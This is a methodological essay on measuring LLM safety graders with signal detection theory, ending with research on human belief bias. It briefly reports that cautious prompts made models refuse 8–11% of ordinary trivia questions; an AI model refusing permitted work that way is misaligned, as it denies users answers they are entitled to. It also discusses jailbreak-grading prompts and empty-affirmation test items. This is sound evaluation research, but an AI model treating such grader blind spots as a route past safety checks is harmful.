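d′ is the distance between two groups of texts, so it depends on the harmless texts as much as on the harmful ones. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, show how much. They collected harmful answers to dangerous requests, had people review them, and compared them with several kinds of harmless answer. One kind was a refusal. Another was an empty affirmation, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. GPT-4o scored all the answers with four published grading prompts. The table shows how often even the lowest-scoring of four harmful answers scored higher than the harmless one. (For the affirmations, a tie counted as half.)

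| Grading prompt | Compared with refusals | Compared with empty affirmations |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | .945 | .632 |
| JailbreakBench | .984 | .506 |
| Fine-tuning Eval | .993 | .128 |
| PAIR | .949 | .086 |

Both columns use the same grader and the same harmful answers. All four prompts look excellent when the harmless texts are refusals, but two of them nearly always fail when the harmless texts are empty affirmations. The JailbreakBench prompt even instructs the grader to treat such affirmations as safe.

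In a crossed design, the harmless texts have to be equally hard on both topics. Suppose a grader flags 84% of the harmful texts on each topic. The harmless texts on neutral topics are plain refusals, and it flags 2% of them. The harmless texts on aversive topics are detailed museum labels, and it flags 31%. Discrimination (d′) then falls from 3.05 on neutral topics to 1.49 on aversive ones, and the criterion (c) falls from +0.53 to −0.25. The difference between refusals and museum labels could explain both drops, even if the topic had no effect.

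The harmful texts need the same care, because instructions for a nerve agent are more dangerous than bad advice about honey. This difference in severity could raise the grader's hit rate on aversive topics even if the grader has no aversion to the topics themselves. Experimenters can ask people to rate the severity of each harmful text and choose texts with similar ratings. They can also have people do the grader's task. If people's d′ is also lower on the aversive topics, the texts there are probably harder to judge, and the grader's lower d′ isn't evidence of a problem with the grader.

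### Who decides the labels?

The labels should come from people or rules, not from a model similar to the grader. A model with the same aversion would label harmless texts on aversive topics as harmful, and the grader's false alarms on those texts would count as hits. A grader scored against its own verdicts would get every text right and show no bias. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, three language models labelled each answer first, and experts inspected only 20% of the cases where all three agreed. If the models shared an aversion, most of the resulting errors would have stayed in the data.

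Rules work well when the experimenter can build the property into the text. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) used 210 short answers written so that each of ten checklist items was definitely present or absent. The changed dates in the Eiffel Tower example work the same way. But people usually have to judge whether a text is harmful, and they disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators agreed with the labels of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, on 72.5% of prompts. They judged 15.2% of all prompts harmful despite a "safe" label, and 12.3% safe despite a "harmful" label. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of a safety classifier's apparent false alarms were on texts that arguably deserved a flag.

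Wrong labels lower d′ because they mix texts that have the property with texts that don't. Suppose a grader's true rates on aversive topics are H = .93 and F = .31, which gives a d′ of 1.97. If 10% of the labels there are wrong, the measured rates are .868 and .372, and d′ is only 1.44. If the labels on neutral topics are all correct, the grader will seem to discriminate worse on aversive topics even if its true d′ is the same on both. So at least two people should label each text, and the experimenter should report their agreement for each topic separately. Leaving out disputed texts also helps, but it makes the test easier, especially on topics with more disputes.

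### Reading the results

In the opening example, a grader with no discrimination appeared to have some. Pooling can also hide discrimination. The next grader discriminates equally well on both topics but has a lower threshold on the aversive one.

| Texts | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topics | .69 | .07 | 1.97 | +0.49 |
| Aversive topics | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| All, with equal numbers in each cell | .81 | .19 | 1.76 | 0 |

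The pooled d′ is too low because combining verdicts made with two different thresholds has the same effect as adding noise to one threshold. The pooled c is 0, so it shows no sign of the shift.

Unequal cells increase the error in pooled d′. If 80% of the harmful texts and 20% of the harmless texts are on aversive topics, as in the opening example, this grader's pooled d′ is 2.37. If the percentages are reversed, it is 1.27. In all of these cases, the grader's d′ within each topic is 1.97. The analyst therefore has to calculate d′ and c within each topic, and can then average the two d′ values to get a single figure.

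Comparing neutral and aversive topics can give four main results. Each row of the table shows a possible result on aversive topics, and the grader's rates on neutral topics are always .69 and .07, as above.

| What changes on aversive topics | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only c | .93 | .31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Only d′ | .50 | .16 | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Both | .69 | .31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Neither | .69 | .07 | 1.97 | +0.49 |

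Aversion predicts a change in the criterion c alone, but such a change doesn't show whether the topic lowered the judge's threshold or made every text look more harmful.

If only d′ falls, the grader misses more harmful texts and flags more harmless ones. Aversion alone would not cause the extra misses. The grader may know too little about the subject, or the texts may be harder to judge.

In the "both" row, false alarms rise from 7% to 31% while hits stay the same, which reflects both bias and a loss of discrimination. An experimenter who looked only at false alarms would probably attribute the whole change to bias. One possible cause is aversion combined with harder texts. Another is that the topic makes harmless texts look worse but adds little to texts that already look harmful.

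If neither changes, the grader doesn't react to these topics in these texts, or the test is too small to detect the reaction. Other topics could still affect the grader.

Experimenters should decide in advance how large a change counts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to a model that assesses damaged buildings, calls a result a pure criterion shift if c changes by more than 0.10 and d′ by at most 0.10. If d′ changes by more than 0.10, the study has to report which of the two changed more. These rules keep researchers from presenting a large shift in c with a small change in d′ as a finding about discrimination. An experiment needs enough texts to measure a difference of 0.10.

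### A second question about the same texts

A lower c on aversive topics means that the grader answers yes more readily there, but the reason might have nothing to do with harm. For example, the grader might answer yes more often whenever a subject is unfamiliar. A second question, such as "Is this text well argued?", helps to distinguish these explanations because yes is a favourable answer to it.

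| What the aversive topic does to the grader | "Is it harmful?" | "Is it well argued?" |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it judge the text less favourably | More yes | Fewer yes |
| Makes it say yes more often | More yes | More yes |
| Makes it say no more often | Fewer yes | Fewer yes |
| Affects only its judgment of harm | More yes | No change |

If a grader answers yes too often on every topic, its criterion c is lower by the same amount on both topics, so the difference in c between them doesn't change. Only a response bias that varies with the topic can be mistaken for aversion.

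The two effects can also occur together. Let a be the shift towards unfavourable answers and y the shift towards yes, both in standard deviations. On aversive topics, c changes by −(a + y) for "harmful" and by a − y for "well argued". If c falls by 0.98 for "harmful" and rises by 0.38 for "well argued", then a = 0.68 and y = 0.30, so about two thirds of the shift on the harm question comes from a less favourable view of the text. This assumes that the topic affects both questions equally strongly, which an experimenter would have to check with further questions.

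Argument quality also has to be balanced across the cells. If the texts on nerve agents really are worse argued, yes is the correct answer for fewer of them. Ideally, each text also has a label for argument quality, so that d′ and c can be calculated separately for the second question.

Language models have answering habits, but these are not necessarily habits of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. When a choice between two labels became a yes-or-no question in English, answers on the "no" side rose by between 31% and 203%. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, but his counts suggest that they lean towards rejecting the statement. When the question was "Do you disagree that …?", GPT-4o answered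 yes 1,918 times, although its choices between the two labels implied only 1,265. The other four models also said yes more often than their label choices implied. Either habit would reduce the yes answers to both "harmful" and "well argued", while aversion to the topic moves the two in opposite directions.

The experimenter should ask the two questions in separate calls to the model. When a grader gives several scores in one answer, a general impression of the text can affect all of them, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli had six models score five aspects of the same essays, either together or in separate calls. After accounting for the essays' real quality, separate calls cut the median correlation between the scores from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell in five of the six models. Separate calls therefore reduce the halo effect but don't remove it.

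### The same comparison as a regression

A probit regression estimates all of these quantities together and shows how uncertain they are. It models the probability of a yes:

P(yes) = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × property + b₂ × topic + b₃ × property × topic + item effect)

Φ reverses the z transform, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Property is coded as +½ for harmful texts and −½ for harmless ones, and topic as +½ for aversive topics and −½ for neutral ones. If we ignore the item effect for now, the coefficients have direct meanings.

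| Coefficient | Meaning | Value for the grader with equal d′ |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average c, with the sign reversed | 0 |
| b₁ | Average d′ | 1.97 |
| b₂ | How much lower c is on aversive topics | 0.98 |
| b₃ | How much higher d′ is on aversive topics | 0 |

For a harmful text on an aversive topic, for instance, the formula gives Φ(0 + 0.985 + 0.49 + 0) = .93, the hit rate in the earlier table. Aversion to the topic would make b₂ positive, while a loss of discrimination would make b₃ negative.

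The coefficients' meanings depend on how the two categories are coded, and many programs code them as 0 and 1 by default. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, shows that with this coding the change in c is −b₂ − b₃/2, so b₂ alone misstates this change whenever d′ also changes. In the "both" row above, 0/1 coding gives a b₂ of 0.98, although c fell by only 0.49.

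The item effect accounts for some texts attracting more yes answers than others, whether or not they are harmful. Statisticians call it a random effect because the model treats the texts as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. In Samara's tutorial, people judge whether their speed-dating partners are interested. Each person judges several partners, and several people judge each partner, so the judgments are not independent, and ignoring this can make the standard errors too small. The same problem arises when several graders read the same texts, so the model then needs effects for graders as well as for texts.

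If a single grader judges each text once, the data can't separate a text's own effect from the rest of the variation, so the random effect has to belong to a group of verdicts, such as a matched pair or all the texts on one subject. A model with a random effect gives the d′ for a typical item, which is larger than the d′ from the pooled rates for the same reason that 1.97 became 1.76 when the two topics were combined. The two estimates are on different scales and should not be compared directly.

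### How many texts?

The standard error of a hit rate based on n texts is √[H(1 − H)/n]. The z transform stretches the scale by 1/φ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H). The same holds for F, so if the verdicts are independent

SE(d′) = √[H(1 − H)/(n₁φ₁²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ₀²)]

where n₁ and φ₁ belong to the harmful texts and n₀ and φ₀ to the harmless ones. The standard error of c is half as large, because c is half the sum of the two z values.

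With H = .84 and F = .16, H(1 − H) and F(1 − F) are both .134, and φ is .243 for both rates. For 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, each of the two terms is about .0227, and the square root of their sum, the standard error of d′, is 0.21. The formula agrees well with a fitted example in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017), which has 150 trials of each kind, with H = .77 and F = .27. The regression gives a standard error of 0.15 for d′, and the formula gives 0.16.

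The difference between two topics has a standard error √2 times as large as the standard error for one topic, because both values are uncertain. The table assumes H is .84 and F is .16 on both topics.

| Texts in each of the four cells | SE of d′ on one topic | SE of the difference in d′ | SE of the difference in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

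A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With 100 texts per cell, an experiment would easily detect a fall of 0.98 in the criterion c, which is more than six standard errors. But the interval for the difference in d′ would extend about 0.6 in each direction. An experimenter who found no significant change in d′ could not conclude that discrimination had stayed the same, since it might have fallen by half a standard deviation. Showing that only the criterion shifted therefore takes far more texts. Narrowing the interval for d′ to 0.10 in each direction, the tolerance in *FearCaut-Qwen*, requires about 3,500 texts per cell, or 14,000 in all.

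Samara's example shows the danger of a small sample. She simulated two groups with the same d′ and different criteria, then fitted the regression. The estimated difference in c was 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.64. Samara correctly describes the result as a criterion difference because she built one into the simulation, but the interval includes zero, so someone with only the data could not have been sure.

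If an unusual subject makes a grader more likely to flag both members of a matched pair, H and F rise and fall together from one sample of pairs to the next. Their difference then varies less than the formula implies and their sum varies more, so the formula overstates the error in d′ and understates the error in c. The analyst can correct for this with a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples of pairs from the data, keeping the two members of each pair together, and measuring how much d′ and c vary across samples. Barrios and Barrios drew 10,000 such samples for their confidence intervals.

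Rates near 0 or 1 need more texts. Estimating z(H) with the same precision takes almost four times as many texts when H is .98 as when it is .84. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also need the half-trial correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, applied the correction only when a rate was 0 or 1. *FearCaut-Qwen* applies it to both hits and false alarms so that the correction can't shift c. A crossed design should apply it to all four cells and have the same number of texts in each. A grader with no misses has a corrected z(H) of 2.58 with 100 harmful texts and 3.02 with 400, so unequal cells could create a spurious difference in d′.

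Having the grader judge the same texts repeatedly is no substitute for adding more texts. Suppose the grader judges each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts ten times and always gives the same answer to the same text. The 2,000 verdicts contain no more information than the first 200, but an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error of 0.07 for d′ instead of 0.21. When the answers do vary, repetition averages out the randomness in the model's sampling, but it does not show how the grader would judge other texts. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 essays three times each and found that one or two scores per essay were enough for a reproducible result. More repetitions would not have made the scores more accurate. In a second collection, two trained people had scored every essay. On three of its four essay tasks, even the best model's averaged scores had larger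 errors than one person's scores measured against the other's.

The number of topics matters for the same reason. Four hundred texts about nerve agents can show how a grader treats nerve agents. To learn how it treats aversive topics in general, an experimenter would do better to use ten texts on each of forty topics and include a random effect for topic in the regression.

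## What do rating scales and ROC curves add to yes/no verdicts?

A set of yes/no verdicts gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate, so the analyst has to assume the shape of the rest of the ROC curve. In a rating design, the grader gives each text a score, for example from 1 for "certainly harmless" to 5 for "certainly harmful". The same texts then yield several points on the curve, so the analyst can check that shape.

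### From counts to a curve

Suppose a grader rates 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

| Rating | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 40 |

Each step of the scale can serve as a threshold. A developer who blocks only texts rated 5 stops 40 harmful texts and 5 harmless ones. Also blocking texts rated 4 raises those counts to 65 and 15. Adding up the counts from the highest rating down gives H and F for each threshold.

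| Ratings that count as a flag | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | .05 | .40 | −1.64 | −0.25 | 1.39 | +0.95 |
| 4 or 5 | .15 | .65 | −1.04 | 0.39 | 1.42 | +0.33 |
| 3 to 5 | .30 | .80 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| 2 to 5 | .60 | .92 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.15 | −0.83 |

Straight lines joining these four points and the end points (0, 0) and (1, 1) divide the area under them into a triangle and four trapezoids, whose areas add up to an AUC of .81.

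This calculation requires no assumptions about the shape of the evidence curves, but its result depends on the number of rating steps, because the straight lines between points run below a curve that bulges upwards. If the same grader had only said yes or no, saying yes to everything it now rates 4 or 5, the single point would give an area of .75. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, therefore advises comparing such areas only between conditions with the same number of possible responses. Matching the number of possible responses may not be enough for a language model, because a grader that used only two of the five scores on aversive topics would have a lower AUC there even if it discriminated just as well.

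### When one kind of text varies more

The equal-variance model predicts that the points form a straight line in z units with a slope of 1, since z(H) = z(F) + d′. The four points in the example do lie close to a line, but a flatter one:

z(H) = 1.24 + 0.87 × z(F)

Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless texts, and a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ for harmful texts. With the threshold at k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ = μ/σ + z(F)/σ, so the slope, s, is 1/σ. A slope of 0.87 means that the standard deviation of the evidence is 1.15 times as large for harmful texts as for harmless ones. That could easily happen if some of the harmful texts were blatant and others subtle.

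When the two standard deviations differ, d′ has no single unit to use. The usual replacement is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by an average of the two standard deviations (the root mean square):

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

If s is 1, d_a equals d′. In the example, d_a is 1.067 × 1.237, or 1.32, which corresponds to an AUC of .82 under the Gaussian model, slightly higher than the trapezoidal estimate.

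The slope matters because a change of threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. In the table, d′ falls from 1.42 to 1.15 as the threshold drops, although the ratings all come from the same grader and the same texts. For two points on the same line,

change in d′ = [2(1 − s)/(1 + s)] × change in c

Lowering c by 1 lowers d′ by 0.14 when s is 0.87 and by 0.40 when s is 0.67. The grader described earlier had a criterion 0.98 lower on aversive topics, while its d′ stayed at 1.97. If its slope had been 0.67, the same kind of shift would have lowered d′ by 0.39. An experimenter with only yes/no verdicts would then have reported both a bias and a loss of discrimination, although only the threshold had moved. With a slope above 1, the grader would instead seem to discriminate better on the topics where it flags more.

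In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. Evidence varied about 1.5 times as much when the target was present as when it was absent, and d′ averaged 1.85, while d_a averaged 1.43. The gap was larger for people with stricter thresholds, as the formula predicts. Unequal variance may not explain the whole gap, because people's confidence ratings often carry less information than the model assumes, which lowers d_a.

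*Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example, modelled on real memory data, which shows that a single pair of rates per observer can rank two observers in the wrong order. Tim recognises 90% of the pictures he has seen but also claims to recognise 50% of new ones. John's rates are 80% and 15%. Their d′ values are 1.28 and 1.88, so John seems to have the better memory. But at a stricter threshold Tim recognises 85% of the old pictures and only 10% of the new ones, and both rates are better than John's. Tim's AUC (which is also the accuracy he would reach in an unbiased forced choice) is .88, and John's is .79. Tim's points don't form a straight line in z units, so d_a would only be approximate for him, but the AUC doesn't depend on that assumption.

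Sometimes a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is good enough. Kornbrot reanalysed data from four people who judged whether lines were long or short, and found that d′ from the yes/no boundary almost matched the value from the whole curve. In that task neither kind of stimulus is the absence of the other, so there is less reason to expect one to vary more than the other. Looking for harm or factual error is more like looking for a visual target, which is either present or absent. I expect slopes below 1 there, but an experimenter has to measure them.

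In a crossed design, ratings produce one curve for each kind of topic. Suppose the ratings above are for neutral topics, and the grader rates 200 texts on aversive topics as follows.

| Rating | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 |

A rating of 5 now gives the point (.15, .65), which required a rating of 4 or 5 on neutral topics. The other points also move one step along, and all stay on the same curve. The grader separates harmful from harmless texts as well as before but gives both higher ratings. The trapezoid AUC is .80 instead of .81 only because the points fall in different places on the curve. As with d′, pooling the two topics would lower the curve, so each topic needs its own curve.

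### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of graded evidence is the grader's written rating. Its main fault is that many graders use only a small part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions across a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar bunching near the top, with frequent ties between better and worse answers. When its graders scored the same answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from the most common one, which is enough noise to hide a real difference between answers when the scores are bunched together.

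A finer rating scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), language models scored pairs of answers, one of which people had preferred. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and in 20% on a 99-point scale. For a small Llama model, the finer scale reduced ties from 35% to 24%.

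Much of the detail missing from a written score is in the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score before it writes one. A grader that gives 7 a probability of .6 and 8 a probability of .4 has an average score of 7.4, while one that gives 7 a probability of .9 and 6 a probability of .1 has an average of 6.9, but both would write 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average picked the preferred answer more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o had given both answers the same score on the 9-point scale, the average picked the preferred one 72% of the time. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on the full distribution usually did better, although the best range for the scale varied with the grader and the dataset.

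For a yes/no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the corresponding score:

p(yes) = probability of "yes" tokens ÷ (probability of "yes" tokens + probability of "no" tokens)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and each total includes variants such as "Yes" and "YES". The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], rank the texts in the same order as the probability p but spread out the extremes. For example, probabilities of .999 and .9999 become log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2. A log-odds threshold of 0 reproduces the choice between yes and no, and the analyst can trace the ROC curve by moving the threshold.

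This method needs access to the probabilities, which some providers don't give. Others report only the 20 most likely tokens, so the probability of "no" may be missing when the probability of "yes" is highest. Refusals are also a problem, because p(yes) doesn't show how much probability went to them. If 95% goes to the opening word of a refusal, p(yes) describes only the remaining 5%. Experimenters who work with aversive topics should therefore also record the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

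Written reasoning before the verdict also reduces the detail in the score probabilities. Once the grader has argued for a score, it gives that score most of the probability. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, reasoning before scoring cut the average spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities from .103 to .039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the reasoning raised accuracy on one benchmark by 6.5 percentage points on average for graders that used the average score, but by only 1.4 points for those that used the most likely score. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may gain more from reasoning than they lose.

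Repeated sampling avoids the need for probabilities. The experimenter asks the same question many times and uses the share of yes answers or the average rating. If the grader reasons before answering, this also averages over different lines of reasoning, whereas probabilities taken after a single line of reasoning reflect only that one. But the repeated calls are expensive, and the method separates extreme cases poorly. A text that gets a yes 99% of the time will get ten yeses in ten calls about nine times out of ten, so it will usually look the same as a text that always gets a yes. With random sampling switched off, repetition normally adds no information.

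### Can temperature move the threshold?

Instead of collecting ratings, an experimenter could try to move the grader's threshold directly. Psychologists do this by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. Temperature looks like a convenient equivalent for language models. Raising it makes sampling more random by shifting probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. Cacioli tested in March 2026 whether temperature shifts the threshold without changing discrimination.

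The experiment tested confidence in factual answers, not grading. Three models each answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Two were small instruction-tuned models, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, and the third was a Llama base model. The evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. A hit was a correct answer whose average log-probability was above the threshold, and a false alarm was a wrong answer above it. The table gives the results for the trivia questions.

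| Model | AUC at temperature 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 | Slope at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | .738 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.07 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | .620 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | .751 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.43 | 0.78 |

The criterion rose with temperature, as Cacioli had predicted, but so did the AUC, by .071 to .146 across the three models and two sets of questions. The models' knowledge did not improve at high temperatures, and the base model's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the answers, so each setting produces a different set of right and wrong answers to tell apart, whereas changing the payoffs in a human experiment leaves the stimuli the same.

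Cacioli also tried prompts that asked for bold or cautious answers, but they did not move the criterion in steps. The cautious prompt made the tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25.

The slopes were below 1 in every condition, from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in human recognition memory. However, these values depend heavily on the analysis. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 equally wide bins, and some bins held few answers. For Mistral at temperature 1.0 this gave a d_a of 1.97, which implies an AUC of .92 under the Gaussian model, while the measured AUC was .71. He warns that Mistral's d_a is unreliable and prefers estimates of about 1.5 from equally filled bins. (His printed formula for d_a also multiplies z(H) by s instead of z(F), which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.)

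A follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), used eight equally filled bins, added a fourth model, and corrected the labels after finding that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. The slopes on the trivia questions now ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, with the Llama base model highest. Most of the change for the original three models came with the new bins, since their slopes were already 0.81, 0.86 and 1.18 before the label correction. In three of the four models, the information log-probability carried about correctness hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. Temperature still isn't a way to move the threshold alone, because it also changes the answers and their accuracy.

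Cacioli used log-probability as the evidence variable, but it was usually no higher for the reference answers than for the model's own mistakes. It did clearly separate the reference answers from randomly chosen wrong answers, with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. Log-probability therefore reflects how natural an answer is for the model as well as whether it is right. A grader's p(yes) at least measures its response to the experimenter's question, but it would also be worth testing against different kinds of wrong answers.

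### Severity without correct labels

Educational testing has a different way to describe strict and lenient raters. The many-facet Rasch model needs several raters who score the same texts, but no correct labels. It estimates how likely a rater is to choose one score over the score just below it:

ln[P(score k + 1) ÷ P(score k)] = quality of the text − severity of the rater − difficulty of the scoring dimension − height of step k

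A severe rater needs a better text before giving any particular score. If the right-hand side is 0.5 for one rater, that rater chooses the higher of the two scores 62% of the time. A rater whose severity is 1 unit greater chooses it 38% of the time for the same text. Severity thus moves all the thresholds together, much as a change in c does. If high scores mean harmful, a "severe" rater in this sense flags fewer texts.

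The criterion c measures a grader's threshold against texts with known labels, while severity compares a grader with the other graders, whose average is set to zero. If every grader in the group gives higher harm scores to texts about nerve agents, the model attributes the increase to the texts. Adding a term for each combination of grader and topic can show that one grader reacts more than the rest, but not that all of them do. The basic model also assumes that all graders discriminate equally well, so it doesn't estimate anything like a separate d′ for each one.

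In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to scores from 17 small open language models, which rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They fitted it separately to scores from eight people. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at .37, and at .69 when the analysis included only the three human experts and the seven largest language models.

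The study then measured how far each summary's score on each dimension differed from the statistical model's prediction, after allowing for severity and the other terms. People and language models had trouble with different cases, and the correlation between their differences from the predictions was only .09. Consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, was relatively hard for the language models, while coherence was relatively hard for people. Correcting for severity therefore doesn't make a language model's errors resemble a person's. The study doesn't report severity values for individual graders, and its news summaries weren't chosen to test aversion to a topic.

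With correct labels, response bias can be detected in a single grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers for required points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which puts c at about −0.9. A standard reliability coefficient that uses no labels did not reveal this leniency, since it was .522 for Haiku's verdicts and .523 for perfect ones.

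### What the AUC hides

Two graders can have the same AUC but differently shaped ROC curves. For example, two graders with a d_a of 1.41 both have an AUC of .84, but one may have a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.67. If a developer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, the first grader catches 18% of the harmful texts and the second catches 36%. At a false alarm rate of 50%, the first catches 92% and the second 88%. Which grader is better therefore depends on the false alarm rate at which the developer will use it.

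The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a grader adds a point to every score, although the share of texts above a fixed cut-off can change. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the two GPT-OSS graders scored solutions under three different prompts, and the scores for each solution were averaged over 64 calls. The prompts changed the scale of the scores but hardly changed the ranking, with correlations above .9. A cut-off that suits one prompt could therefore flag far too many texts under another, even if the AUC barely changes.

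The five-point grader from the start of this section shows how much the cut-off can matter. Suppose two developers use it on a collection in which one text in a hundred is harmful. One flags everything rated 2 or higher, and the other flags only texts rated 5. Both can truthfully report an AUC of .81, but the first flags 60% of the collection and misses 8% of the harmful texts, while the second flags 5% and misses 60%.

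## What did psychologists find when they asked whether belief distorts judgments of logic?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run a crossed experiment on human judges, with logical validity as the property being judged and believability in place of topic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. People often accept invalid arguments when they already believe the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. One example is "All flowers have petals, all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. An argument of the same form, "All dogs have legs, all tables have legs, so all tables are dogs," has a false conclusion. As with a grader's reaction to nerve agents, the question is whether belief makes people readier to say "valid" or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

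### The original finding

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) set the pattern for later studies in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave students syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. The table shows the four kinds of argument, slightly reworded, and the share of people who accepted each. The percentages are from *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013) and combine three experiments with 120 people.

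| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (89%) | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (56%) |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (71%) | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (10%) |

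In the top left argument, the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes, so the conclusion follows. In the bottom left one, every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette, so the conclusion doesn't follow, but most people accepted it anyway. Evans and colleagues gave clearer instructions in the third experiment, telling people twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed from the statements given, but 67% still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

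H is the share of valid arguments that people accept, and F is the share of invalid arguments they accept. H − F is .46 for unbelievable conclusions and only .18 for believable ones. Psychologists call the difference, .28, the interaction index. For decades, most took a positive index to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They also suggested that people don't fully understand logical necessity, and so fall back on belief when the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion. Trippas reviews six theories that try to explain the interaction and finds evidence against each. For instance, people spend longer on believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, which is odd if they accept the believable ones without checking.

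### How a lower threshold creates the interaction

The interaction can appear even if belief has no effect on reasoning, for example when a person has a d′ of 1 for every argument but a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions.

| Conclusion | c | H | F | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | 0 | .69 | .31 | .38 | 1 |
| Believable | −1 | .93 | .69 | .24 | 1 |

The interaction index is .14, although the person discriminates equally well in both rows. Lowering the threshold raised F by .38 but H by only .24, because H was already high. On an ROC plot, both points lie on the same curve, which flattens towards the top.

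The index would be a fair measure of reasoning only if shifting the threshold changed H and F by the same amount. In this example, H would then be .69 + .38 = 1.07, which is impossible. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the false interaction more statistically significant.

The size and even the direction of the false interaction depend on where the two thresholds lie. If c were +0.5 for unbelievable conclusions and −0.5 for believable ones, H − F would be the same for both and the index would be zero. If c were +1 and 0, the index would be −0.14, and the person would seem to reason better about believable conclusions.

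### The challenge from Dube, Rotello and Heit

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this had happened in the research on belief bias. In three experiments, people judged whether syllogisms were valid and then rated their confidence, which gave several points on each ROC curve. The curves were bent, as signal detection theory predicts, and the points for believable and unbelievable arguments fell close to a single curve. Dube and his colleagues concluded that belief changes how readily people accept an argument but not how well they reason.

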